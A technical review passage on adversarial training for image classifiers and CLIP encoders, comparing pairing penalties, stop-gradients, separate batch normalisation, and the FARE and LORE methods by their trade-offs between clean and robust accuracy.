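The main runs used a weight of only 0.0001, so the table's losses of up to one point in clean accuracy come from a light penalty. A researcher who raised the weight to gain more robustness should expect a larger loss. The sweep can't predict how much larger it would be for the 110-layer networks in the main CIFAR-10 comparisons, because it used a smaller network and didn't repeat the comparison with ensemble or cascade training.

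Mosbach and colleagues used one ALP weight per dataset, 1 on MNIST and 0.5 on the other two. At a better weight, pairing might reduce clean accuracy by more or less than their results show. A fair test would tune the weight on separate validation images and then measure accuracy on the test set, because choosing the weight that scores best on the test images would make the loss in clean accuracy look smaller than it is.

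### Comparing at equal robust accuracy

Judging whether pairing is an efficient way to gain robustness requires comparing it with other changes that trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, such as a stronger training attack. Even a full sweep of one penalty doesn't provide that comparison. A better test is to train each method at several settings, plot clean against robust accuracy, and compare the methods' clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy.

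In the TRADES experiments of Zhang and colleagues, raising β from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 87.01% to 81.72% and raised robust accuracy from 44.68% to 50.64%. A new penalty that reached 84% clean and 48% robust accuracy would lose about 3 points of clean accuracy compared with the β = 1 network and gain more than 2 compared with the β = 5 network. A straight line between those two networks gives about 84.1% clean accuracy at 48% robust accuracy, so the new penalty would do about as well as adjusting β.

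Mosbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results cover too few settings to show how much clean accuracy adversarial training alone would have to lose to match the robustness of half-adversarial training with ALP. Under their strongest attack, half-adversarial training with ALP had 10.5% robust accuracy, while neither network with adversarial training alone exceeded 7.3%.

The attack also has to be the same for every method, preferably full AutoAttack. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40. This made its accuracies about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. In the part of the TRADES curve discussed above, half a point of robust accuracy corresponds to about 0.4 points of clean accuracy. Comparing a result from the reduced attack with one from the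 leaderboard could therefore give the first method a spurious advantage almost half as large as the losses Na and colleagues found.

Measuring robust accuracy also requires repeated runs. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. For each network, they measured the share of test images for which software could prove that no adversarial example existed within a small perturbation limit. This share averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, while clean accuracy varied by only 0.057 points. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because they stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% clean accuracy. The networks also had no adversarial training. In the reruns of adversarially trained networks described above, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was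 less than 0.2 points.

Waseda and colleagues come closer to this design by reporting clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for each version of their loss, on two datasets and two architectures.

### Accuracy by class

None of the three papers in the table reports per-class clean accuracy, which would help test Na and colleagues' conjecture about clean images of other classes.

Per-class accuracy is measured less precisely than overall accuracy. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so at 92.3% accuracy the standard error for one class is about 0.8 points. A ten-point drop for dogs would be obvious, but a one-point drop in every class would not stand out in any single class. Checking ten classes also raises the risk of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, at least one class will appear to change significantly about 40% of the time when nothing has changed. Researchers can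 reduce this risk by predicting, before they run the test, which classes will lose accuracy.

### What the sum of clean and robust accuracy hides

Some papers combine clean and robust accuracy into one score. Wang and colleagues compare their method with nine others on CIFAR-100 by the mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. The sum of the two accuracies ranks methods in the same order as their mean. The table gives this sum for Mosbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, using robust accuracy under their strongest attack.

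| Network | Clean | Robust | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 81.7 | 1.7 | 83.4 |
| Undefended | 83.0 | 0.0 | 83.0 |
| ALP, classification loss on clean images only | 71.5 | 10.7 | 82.2 |
| Half-adversarial | 73.8 | 7.3 | 81.1 |
| Half-adversarial with ALP | 70.4 | 10.5 | 80.9 |

The two networks with almost no robustness have the highest sums of clean and robust accuracy. Adding ALP to half-adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points and raises robust accuracy by 3.2, so the sum barely changes.

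*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports the mean alongside a score called NRR, whose values match the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. The harmonic mean is low whenever either accuracy is low, so the undefended network scores zero. Adding ALP to half-adversarial training raises NRR from 13.3 to 18.3, although it lowers the mean. The two scores disagree because they weight a point of robust accuracy differently.

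That value depends on how often attacks occur. If an attacker perturbs a share $q$ of the images, overall accuracy is:

$$(1-q) \times \text{clean accuracy} + q \times \text{robust accuracy}$$

The plain mean assumes that $q$ is one half. Adding ALP to half-adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improves overall accuracy only if the attacker perturbs more than about 52% of the images. In Na and colleagues' ensemble comparison, the pivot loss lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 point and raised accuracy under iterative FGSM at ε = 4 by 17.2 points, so the break-even share is only about 5%. However, the attack took five steps, and a stronger one that shrank the gain would raise that share.

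## Does treating the clean embedding as fixed protect clean accuracy?

A stop-gradient on the clean embedding doesn't reliably protect clean accuracy by itself. It helps more when the network also normalises clean and adversarial images separately. The main evidence comes from Waseda and colleagues (first posted in 2024, published at ICLR 2025). Their experiments include a comparison of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without the stop-gradient, which the original work on the pivot loss lacked.

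### Two halves of the symmetric penalty

Waseda and colleagues write a symmetric penalty as the average of two one-sided ones, where sg marks a stop-gradient:

$$D(h', h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D(h', \mathrm{sg}(h)) + D(h, \mathrm{sg}(h'))\big]$$

The first part pulls the adversarial embedding toward the clean one, as the pivot loss does, and the second pulls the clean embedding toward the adversarial one. Waseda and colleagues say in their conference slides that the second part causes the conflict with classification.

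The equation is correct for the penalty's value but not for its gradient. For the clean embedding (3, 1) and the adversarial embedding (1, 2) used earlier, both sides equal 5. But the gradient with respect to the adversarial embedding is (−4, 2) for the symmetric penalty and only (−2, 1) for the right-hand side, because the stop-gradient blocks the second part's contribution. The true gradient is the sum of the two one-sided gradients, so implementing the right-hand side as written would halve the strength of the penalty.

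### Gradient conflict

Two losses conflict when their gradients point in broadly opposite directions. Waseda and colleagues measured this conflict between the classification loss and the pairing penalty in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With the symmetric penalty, the gradients conflicted for more than 40% of the network's parameters, mostly because of the part of the penalty that pulls clean embeddings toward adversarial ones. Treating the clean embedding as fixed, by adding a stop-gradient, raised the average cosine similarity between the two gradients from 0.06 to 0.68.

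A similarity of 0.06 means that the gradients were almost unrelated, not opposed. If a parameter counts as conflicting when the two losses would move it in opposite directions, two random gradients would conflict on about half the parameters. Waseda and colleagues found roughly that share in a separate test across batch sizes. The test does at least show that the conflict wasn't due to small batches.

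They explain the harm with a single linear layer. With weights $W$ and perturbation $\delta$, the clean features are $W^\top x$ and the adversarial ones are $W^\top x + W^\top\delta$. Pulling the clean features toward the adversarial ones would contaminate them with $W^\top\delta$, which depends on an attack that can't be inferred from the clean image.

This treats the features as free to move, whereas training can only change $W$. For the squared distance, the gradients with respect to $W$ are:

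$$\underbrace{2x'(W^\top\delta)^\top}_{\text{adversarial toward clean}} \qquad \underbrace{-2x(W^\top\delta)^\top}_{\text{clean toward adversarial}} \qquad \underbrace{2\delta(W^\top\delta)^\top}_{\text{sum}}$$

Since $x'$ is almost the same image as $x$, the first two gradients nearly cancel, so if one agrees with the classification gradient, the other must oppose it. Their sum only reduces the layer's response to the perturbation, which is what a defence should do. The gradients also nearly cancel in a deep network whenever a small perturbation barely changes the derivatives. Much of the measured conflict may therefore come from splitting the penalty in two, and it isn't strong evidence that the symmetric version damages clean features.

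Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *ExGrad* that angles between gradients don't measure how an update changes the margins of adversarial examples, so they measure that change directly by taking small trial steps. Their method combines a gradient from clean images with two from adversarial images, one of them computed after perturbing the network's weights. It soon gave the clean gradient a negative coefficient in most batches. On CIFAR-100, the mildest version still reached 57.80% clean accuracy, compared with 53.96% for a baseline that used only the gradient with perturbed weights, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.75 points higher. The combined update usually still had a positive component along the clean gradient, because the adversarial gradients overlap with it. The experiments don't include a pairing penalty, but they show that subtracting a loss's gradient need not harm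 the accuracy that the loss is meant to improve.

### The stop-gradient alone

The table shows how accuracy changed when Waseda and colleagues added the stop-gradient and separate batch normalisation, one at a time and together. All four networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and the accuracies are percentages.

| Stop-gradient | Separate batch normalisation | Gradient similarity | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
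|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.06 | 82.93 | 48.89 | 46.50 |
| Yes | No | 0.68 | 82.47 | 48.57 | 45.21 |
| No | Yes | 0.14 | 84.35 | 51.34 | 47.96 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.59 | 85.51 | 51.46 | 49.30 |

The stop-gradient alone lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.3. With separate normalisation already in place, it raised them by 1.2 and 1.3 points. The network whose gradients conflicted least had the lowest accuracy of the four on every measure, so removing the conflict isn't enough to improve accuracy.

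The losses are small. Over five runs of the full method, the standard deviation was 0.19 points for clean accuracy and 0.47 points for accuracy under AutoAttack. If the networks in the table vary as much and each comes from a single run, both losses are a little under two standard deviations of the difference, while the gain in clean accuracy from adding the stop-gradient to separate normalisation is more than four standard deviations.

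The stop-gradient alone improved the balance between clean and robust accuracy only for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and for a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10. Separate normalisation helped consistently.

Waseda and colleagues think the stop-gradient has a side effect that can outweigh its benefit. It removes half of the penalty's gradient, which lets clean and adversarial features drift further apart during training, and they measured a larger distance between the two. This makes it harder for layers to normalise both kinds of image together. Tuning the penalty weight separately with and without the stop-gradient would show how much of the problem comes from a weaker penalty.

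### Why normalisation matters

Batch normalisation standardises each feature using the other images in the batch. It subtracts the batch's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time, the network uses running averages of the means and variances from training.

Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean is 1 and the variance is 2. An average clean image then gets a normalised value of −0.71 and an average adversarial one gets 0.71. Normalising the groups separately gives both a value of 0. Separate normalisation thus removes any shift common to all adversarial copies, which is part of the gap that the pairing penalty would otherwise have to reduce.

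In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained 152-layer networks on ImageNet and tested them with 2,000 steps of targeted PGD at 16/255. Training only on adversarial images gave 39.2% robust accuracy. Adding clean images reduced it to 20.9%, and adding ALP as well raised it only to 23.0%. When clean and adversarial images had separate normalisation layers, the network trained on both scored 38.3% without ALP and 35.3% with it.

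ALP therefore gained 2 points with shared normalisation and lost 3 with separate normalisation. Part of ALP's apparent benefit in other mixed-training experiments might also come from compensating for shared normalisation. Xie and Yuille's 23.0% is far above the 0.6% that Engstrom and colleagues measured on the released ALP model. Xie and Yuille attribute the difference mainly to training settings. Even so, accuracy in both shared-normalisation networks was still falling as the attack took more steps.

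Xie and Yuille proposed that clean and adversarial images come from two different domains, and that a single normalisation layer can't represent the statistics of both well. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tested this by separating the statistics from the learned scale and shift. They trained ResNet-18 networks on equal parts clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images, without a pairing penalty. In the table, networks with two sets of statistics, or two sets of scale and shift, use the adversarial set at test time.

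| What is separate | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.06 | 7.03 | 93.70 | 0.48 |
| Scale and shift | 81.86 | 44.63 | 60.02 | 23.43 |
| Statistics | 85.49 | 42.96 | 55.91 | 10.64 |
| Both | 82.77 | 46.19 | 61.84 | 23.14 |

At the larger limit, separating only the scale and shift gave as much robustness as separating everything, while separating only the statistics gave less than half as much. At 8/255, either change alone was nearly enough. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also found that the statistics of adversarial images and of equally noisy images differ from those of clean images by about the same amount. They suggest that the network needs some separate parameters for each of its two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness.

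Waseda and colleagues separated the statistics and the learned parameters at the same time, so their ablation doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. The running means changed less from epoch to epoch with separate layers, which fits the explanation based on statistics but doesn't rule out the other.

The network with no separate components scored 49.75% under ten steps of PGD at 8/255 but only 7.03% under AutoAttack. Waseda and colleagues' symmetric network also shared its normalisation but scored 46.50% under AutoAttack. The pairing penalty may have prevented a similar drop, though the two papers' training settings also differ.

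### The full method

Waseda and colleagues call their complete method AR-AT, for asymmetric representation-regularised adversarial training. It adds a predictor $q$, a small network that transforms the adversarial features before the penalty compares them with the clean ones. In simplified form, the loss is:

$$\alpha L(\theta, x', y) + \beta L(\theta_{aux}, x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(q(h'), \mathrm{sg}(h_{aux})\big)$$

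The subscript *aux* marks values that the network computes with the normalisation layers reserved for clean images. All other weights are the same for both images, and $D$ is the cosine distance. A heuristic adjusts α and β during training. The classifier doesn't use the predictor's output.

Adding the predictor to the best network in the ablation raised clean accuracy from 85.51% to 86.29% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.46% to 52.40%. On CIFAR-100, it raised clean accuracy from 67.04% to 67.64%. Waseda and colleagues attribute the gain to steadier training, since the predictor reduced the size of the gradients and the change in adversarial features between epochs. The predictor also loosens the pairing, because the adversarial features only have to predict the clean ones, not equal them. When the network had separate normalisation but no stop-gradient, adding the predictor slightly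 lowered both clean and PGD accuracy.

The default version also compares several sets of features from the network's last stage. On ResNet-18, it reached 87.93% clean accuracy, compared with 86.28% when the penalty used only the final embedding, and robust accuracy hardly changed.

AR-AT uses the adversarial normalisation layers for every test image, because it isn't known at test time which images are adversarial. With the clean layers instead, the same network scored 92.84% on clean images and 1.98% under PGD. The fixed reference in training comes from these clean layers, so it is the embedding of an almost ordinary, undefended classifier, not the one the deployed network computes for the clean image.

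This could explain why the stop-gradient works better alongside separate normalisation. Protecting the clean embedding is more useful when it comes from a more accurate classifier. AR-AT then resembles LBGAT and ARREST, which take their reference from a second network. Waseda and colleagues also tried giving clean and adversarial images separate networks. This improved the results of the symmetric penalty and of the version without separate normalisation, but AR-AT did better with shared weights.

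A heavier penalty didn't always lower clean accuracy. On WideResNet-34-10, raising the penalty's weight λ from 10 to 100 increased clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.21% to 91.29% and accuracy under PGD from 48.71% to 52.24%. On ResNet-18, raising λ from 10 to 120 lowered clean accuracy from 87.90% to 86.46%. The sweep doesn't include a network trained with λ = 0, so it doesn't measure the penalty's total effect.

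### Clean accuracy at equal robustness

The next table compares AR-AT with Waseda and colleagues' own runs of adversarial training and TRADES. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | TRADES | AR-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.77 / 42.42 | 81.25 / 48.54 | 87.82 / 49.02 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.06 / 46.26 | 84.33 / 51.75 | 90.89 / 50.77 |
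| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.82 / 19.50 | 54.74 / 23.60 | 67.51 / 23.38 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 59.83 / 23.94 | 57.61 / 26.88 | 72.51 / 24.18 |

AR-AT has much higher clean accuracy in all four settings, but TRADES is more robust in three of them. On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, Waseda and colleagues also trained AR-AT with a limit of 9/255, and it then beat TRADES on both measures, with 89.83% clean accuracy and 52.60% accuracy under AutoAttack. They also trained a stronger variant of TRADES, which perturbs the weights as well as the images, at several limits. At 5/255, it reached 52.63% robust accuracy and 87.76% clean accuracy. At nearly equal robustness, AR-AT's clean accuracy was therefore about 2 points higher than this variant's, compared with the 6.6-point difference between AR-AT and ordinary TRADES in the table.

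The baseline for adversarial training also looks weak. Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 and got 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% under AutoAttack, more than 4 points above the 42.42% in the table. Against that baseline, AR-AT's gain in robustness shrinks from 6.6 points to 2.3, while its lead in clean accuracy remains about 5 points. AR-AT's clean accuracy is still lower than that of ordinary training, which Waseda and colleagues report as 94.17%.

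### Matching embeddings and crowded classes

The network trained with the symmetric penalty matched clean and adversarial embeddings very closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9985 (an angle of about 3 degrees). But when Waseda and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 2,000 clean test images in two dimensions, the classes were less separated than with AR-AT.

AR-AT's similarity was 0.9450 (an angle of about 19 degrees), barely above ordinary adversarial training's 0.9423 and below TRADES's 0.9693. Its higher accuracy therefore didn't require unusually close embeddings, which fits Wang and colleagues' view that the two representations need not match.

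The plot is weak evidence about decision boundaries, because UMAP, the algorithm that produced it, is designed to preserve which points are neighbours and can distort the distances between clusters. The similarity of 0.9985 between clean and adversarial copies is also ambiguous. If the symmetric penalty had pushed all embeddings into a narrow cone, the copies would be very similar, but so would images of different classes. Comparing 0.9985 with the similarity between classes would show whether this happened.

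### The same changes in TRADES

Waseda and colleagues also made TRADES asymmetric. They added separate normalisation, a stop-gradient on the clean prediction and cross-entropy on adversarial images, and they put the adversarial prediction first in the KL divergence. They left out the predictor. The results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25 | 48.54 |
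| Asymmetric TRADES | 85.62 | 48.58 |
| Asymmetric, without stop-gradient | 82.13 | 48.97 |
| Asymmetric, without separate normalisation | 80.90 | 49.93 |

The complete version gained 4.4 points of clean accuracy at the same robustness. Removing either the stop-gradient or the separate normalisation lost most of that gain, so the two changes again worked best together. The version without separate normalisation was the most robust of the four, which suggests that separate normalisation layers can raise clean accuracy but reduce robustness somewhat.

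Standard TRADES pulls only weakly on confident clean predictions, so the size of the stop-gradient's effect is surprising. Reversing the KL divergence strengthens that pull. For the clean cat and its attacked copy used earlier, the reversal raises the gradient on the clean cat logit from 0.36 to 0.60 and changes the gradient on the attacked copy's cat logit from −0.60 to −0.53. If the version without the stop-gradient kept the reversed order, the loss pulled unusually strongly on its clean predictions, and the stop-gradient might matter less in standard TRADES.

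### Later work and open questions

No independent group seems to have repeated the ablation. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* credits AR-AT's one-sided penalty with a significant improvement in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is a fair description of the full method, but the stop-gradient alone produced no such improvement on ResNet-18.

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about training language models. It considers a penalty on the squared difference between a model's losses in two contexts, one with reliable supervision and one with noisy supervision. If the reliable loss is 0.2 and the noisy loss is 0.8, the penalty is 0.36. Raising the reliable loss to 0.4 cuts the penalty to 0.16, although the model has only become worse. A stop-gradient on the reliable loss removes this incentive from the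 penalty, and the paper limits its claim to the penalty itself.

Networks without batch normalisation remain untested. Vision transformers typically use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics within a single image, so the statistics of clean and adversarial images never mix. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether separate layers would help there. Separate layers might help if the scale and shift matter most, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found at the larger limit, because layer normalisation has those parameters too. Xie and Yuille used group normalisation, which also works on one image at a time, and *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) uses networks with no normalisation layers. Adding a stop-gradient to a pairing penalty in such a network would test the stop-gradient's effect without interference from mixed batch statistics.

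Waseda and colleagues didn't measure the margins between clean images and other classes either. Their gains in clean accuracy could come from less drift toward particular boundaries, less crowding of all the classes, or a more accurate reference. Measuring per-class margins in the four networks of their main ablation would help separate these explanations.

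## Which other changes to the penalty preserve clean accuracy?

A stop-gradient leaves two possible causes of lost accuracy in place. The clean reference still comes from the network being trained, and the penalty still does nothing to keep different classes apart. Some methods therefore take the reference from another network, and others also push classes apart. LORE, which combines a frozen reference network with a limit on how far clean embeddings may move, preserves many points of clean accuracy. The evidence for pushing classes apart is weaker, because published tests rarely separate its effect from that of other changes.

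### A second network as the reference

When another network supplies the reference, the pairing penalty becomes:

$$\lambda \, D\big(r_\theta(x'), r_\phi(x)\big)$$

Here θ denotes the weights of the defended network and φ those of the reference network, which processes only clean images. LBGAT trains the two networks together, so the reference is inaccurate early in training, whereas ARREST uses a reference that has already finished ordinary training and is accurate from the start.

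With a fixed reference, a network also can no longer drive the penalty to zero by shrinking its embeddings or mapping every image to the same point. If the reference embedding is 4 for a cat and −4 for a dog, mapping both adversarial copies to 0 leaves a squared distance of 16 for each. In LBGAT the reference can change during training, but its cross-entropy loss keeps the classes apart.

The main risk is that the defended network can't match its target. An ordinary network may rely on fine details that a small perturbation can overwrite. The defended network has to match the reference using only the attacked copy, so it can't always recover features that depend on those details. Training then produces a compromise that may be inaccurate on clean images too. The second network also adds computation, especially if it has to be trained as well.

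### FARE and vision-language encoders

The same idea is now used for CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them on captioned images from the web so that matching images and captions have similar embeddings. CLIP can classify an image without any training on the specific classes. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "This is a photo of a cat", and CLIP predicts the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding.

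Shifts in CLIP's clean embeddings are harmful because its text embeddings stay fixed, whereas an ordinary classifier's final layer can adapt when the embeddings move. Larger systems such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which answer questions about images, also use CLIP's image encoder and depend on its original embeddings.

Schlarmann and colleagues introduced FARE in 2024 to make the image encoder robust without retraining everything that depends on it. If $\phi_0$ is the original encoder, which stays frozen, and $\phi_\theta$ the copy being fine-tuned, the loss for an image is:

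$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi_\theta(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

In FARE, the attack looks for the perturbation that moves the embedding furthest from the original, and training reduces that distance. FARE uses no labels, text or cross-entropy. TeCoA, an earlier method for CLIP, needs labels because it matches adversarial images to the text embeddings of their classes.

### Why clean embeddings still move

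The reference $\phi_0(x)$ is fixed, but fine-tuning can move the encoder's own clean embedding $\phi_\theta(x)$, which is the one CLIP uses afterward. FARE has no separate term to hold this embedding in place, though its loss limits the movement indirectly. The attacker may leave the image unchanged, so the worst-case distance is never smaller than the clean distance. If training could reduce the loss to zero, the clean embeddings would match the originals exactly. It can't, so the clean embeddings move when that lowers the loss.

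The linear encoder used earlier to illustrate drift shows how this happens. Its original weights are (1, 1). A clean image of class A at (1, 0) has embedding 1, a clean image of class B at (0, −1) has embedding −1, and the boundary lies at 0. Suppose an attacker can change the second feature by up to 0.8. The best first weight is still 1. If the second weight is $v$, between 0 and 1, the attack can move A's embedding 0.8$v$ from its target and B's embedding 1 − 0.2$v$ from its target. The total FARE loss is:

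$$0.64v^2 + (1 - 0.2v)^2$$

This is smallest at $v \approx 0.29$. Clean B's embedding is then −0.29, so it has moved most of the way to the boundary even though its reference is still −1.

In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) measured this movement in CLIP. Early in training with FARE, clean embeddings moved away from the originals and clean accuracy dropped sharply. The embeddings moved further when the perturbation limit was larger.

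### LORE's constraint

LORE keeps FARE's loss and adds an explicit limit on the movement of clean embeddings:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi_\theta(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi_\theta(x) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The constraint applies to almost every training image. The most common setting in the CLIP runs is ρ = 0.1, which lets an embedding move by up to 32% of its original length because the formula compares squared lengths. In the linear example, this limit keeps $v$ at 0.68 or above, so clean B stays at −0.68 or below, but the adversarial loss rises from 0.94 to 1.04.

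Unlike a stop-gradient, this constraint limits drift whatever its cause. With a fixed linear classifier, an image keeps its class if its original embedding is further from every decision boundary than the constraint allows it to move. The guarantee is looser for CLIP. Khodabandeh and colleagues prove that an image's cosine similarity to any text embedding changes by at most $2\sqrt{\rho}$, or 0.63 when ρ is 0.1. At that ρ, the embedding can turn by at most 18 degrees, which gives a tighter limit of about 0.32, but a change of that size could still alter which class ranks first.

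To enforce the constraint, LORE gives each image a multiplier λ(x), which sets how much its clean distance counts:

$$\max_\omega \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\delta \|\phi_\theta(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_\omega(x)\big(\|\phi_\theta(x) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2 - \rho\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\big)\Big]$$

A small two-layer network with weights ω computes the multiplier from the frozen embedding, and its output is always positive. For each batch, training proceeds as follows:

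1. PGD generates adversarial copies in ten steps, using the current encoder.
2. The encoder takes five gradient steps that lower the whole expression, with the copies and multipliers fixed.
3. The multiplier network takes one gradient step that raises the expression.

The last step increases the multiplier for images that break the constraint and reduces it for those that satisfy it. Suppose the original embedding has a squared length of 100, so the allowance is 10 when ρ is 0.1. If the clean embedding is at a squared distance of 14 from the original, it exceeds the allowance and its multiplier rises. If the squared distance is 6, the multiplier falls, which leaves the encoder freer to improve robustness. Because one network computes all the multipliers, an update for one image also changes the multipliers for other images.

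A simpler alternative adds the clean distance to FARE's loss with one fixed weight. Khodabandeh and colleagues trained CLIP this way with several weights and compared the results with LORE at ten values of ρ. LORE gave higher robust accuracy at similar clean accuracy. They also tried a single learned multiplier for all images. This enforces the constraint only on average, so one image's embedding can move far if the others stay close. Clean accuracy was about the same as with a multiplier per image, but robust accuracy was lower.

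### LORE compared with FARE

The table shows results for a CLIP image encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet. The columns marked "other" give the average over 13 other datasets that the encoder was not fine-tuned on. Robust accuracy is measured with an attack limit of 2/255, and all figures are percentages. The original CLIP scored 59.8% on clean ImageNet images, 64.0% on the other datasets and 0.0% under attack.

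| Training limit | Clean ImageNet, FARE | Clean ImageNet, LORE | Clean other, FARE | Clean other, LORE | Robust other, FARE | Robust other, LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.6 | 57.4 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 |
| 2/255 | 52.9 | 55.7 | 54.1 | 57.0 | 26.7 | 29.6 |
| 4/255 | 42.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 50.2 | 30.1 | 35.0 |
| 8/255 | 27.6 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 41.2 | 23.8 | 31.9 |

LORE does better in every comparison. Its lead in clean accuracy grows with the training limit, as does the drift it was designed to restrict. The lead is even larger when the two methods are about equally robust. LORE trained at 2/255 and FARE trained at 4/255 have almost the same robust accuracy on the other datasets, but LORE's clean accuracy is 12 points higher. This similarity in robustness depends on the attack, since at an attack limit of 4/255 the same FARE encoder has a robust accuracy of 18.2% and the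 LORE encoder has 10.8%.

DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels or text, provides a clearer comparison. When its small version was trained and attacked at 4/255, robust accuracy on ImageNet was 30.7% with FARE and 30.3% with LORE. Clean accuracy was 69.2% with FARE and 77.3% with LORE.

Adding a constraint can't reduce the lowest adversarial loss an encoder could reach, yet LORE has higher robust accuracy than FARE. Khodabandeh and colleagues think the constraint steers training away from poor solutions. Higher clean accuracy also helps, since an attacked image counts as correct only if the clean version does. For the encoders trained at 4/255, robust accuracy on the other datasets is 67% of clean accuracy with FARE and 70% with LORE, so most of LORE's lead under attack reflects its higher clean accuracy.

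Another possible reason is the amount of training. The two methods trained for the same number of epochs, but LORE updates its encoder five times per batch, and raising that number from one improved both its clean and robust accuracy. If FARE made only one update per batch, the comparison favours LORE. This is less of a concern because LORE often reached a given robust accuracy in fewer minutes than FARE.

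The evaluation used reasonably strong attacks, the two PGD-based parts of AutoAttack with 100 steps each, but did not include FAB or Square Attack. In a separate test of the encoders trained at 4/255, Square Attack did less damage than these gradient attacks, so that test showed no sign of gradient masking.

Some of the most dramatic figures are less reliable. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a larger CLIP encoder trained at 8/255 had 26.5% clean accuracy with FARE and 70.5% with LORE. The 44-point gap looks more like a failed FARE run than the usual benefit of the constraint, because another architecture in the same test showed a gap of 11 points. That architecture's robust accuracies are also suspect, because they are higher at an attack limit of 8/255 than at 4/255. This can't happen if the attack works properly, since the larger limit allows every perturbation that the smaller one does.

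LORE still loses accuracy on clean images, especially when they differ from the training data. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the original CLIP scored 46.1%, LORE trained at 2/255 scored 23.0% and FARE scored 18.4%. The constraint applies to ImageNet photographs, so it doesn't guarantee anything about satellite images. LORE also needs a good pre-trained encoder and a choice of ρ, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.2 in these experiments. But ρ is easier to interpret than a loss weight because it sets how far an embedding may move.

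### Three ways to push classes apart

Limiting how far embeddings can move preserves the original arrangement of classes, whether or not it was a good one. Other methods try to improve the arrangement by pushing classes apart, which would directly counter the drift toward a boundary that Na and colleagues suspected.

Mao and colleagues use a triplet loss in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*. Each triplet has an anchor, a positive and a negative. The anchor $x'_a$ is an adversarial image, the positive $x_p$ is a clean image of the same class, and the negative $x_n$ is a clean image of another class. With embeddings $h$ and a chosen margin $m$, the loss is:

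$$\max\big(0,\; D(h(x'_a), h(x_p)) - D(h(x'_a), h(x_n)) + m\big)$$

The distance is based on the angle between embeddings. Suppose an attacked cat is 0.4 from a clean cat and 0.3 from a clean dog, and the margin is 0.1. The loss is 0.2, so training pulls the attacked cat toward the clean cat and pushes the attacked cat and the clean dog apart. Once the clean dog is at least 0.1 further from the attacked cat than the clean cat is, the loss is zero and the pulling and pushing stop.

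The triplet loss differs from a pairing penalty even without the negative, because the positive is another image of the same class, not the clean image the anchor was made from. Most images of other classes are already far enough from the anchor that they produce no gradient, so Mao and colleagues use the closest one in a small batch as the negative. The complete method, TLA, adds the triplet loss and a penalty on the length of the embeddings to cross-entropy on adversarial images.

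In Adv-DPNP, the push acts on classes instead of individual images. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, give each class a prototype, a vector that serves both as the centre of the class and as its weights in the final layer. All prototypes have the same length. One term in the loss pulls clean and adversarial embeddings toward the prototype $c_j$ of their class, and another pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival, $c_j^{neg}$. With $M$ classes and embedding entries indexed by $i$, the separating term is:

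$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_i \sqrt{\big|c_{j,i} - c^{neg}_{j,i}\big|}$$

The square root makes the push stronger when two entries are closer together. Its slope is 5 when they differ by 0.01, but only 0.5 when they differ by 1. The loss also contains classification terms for both versions of each image and a KL penalty like the one in TRADES.

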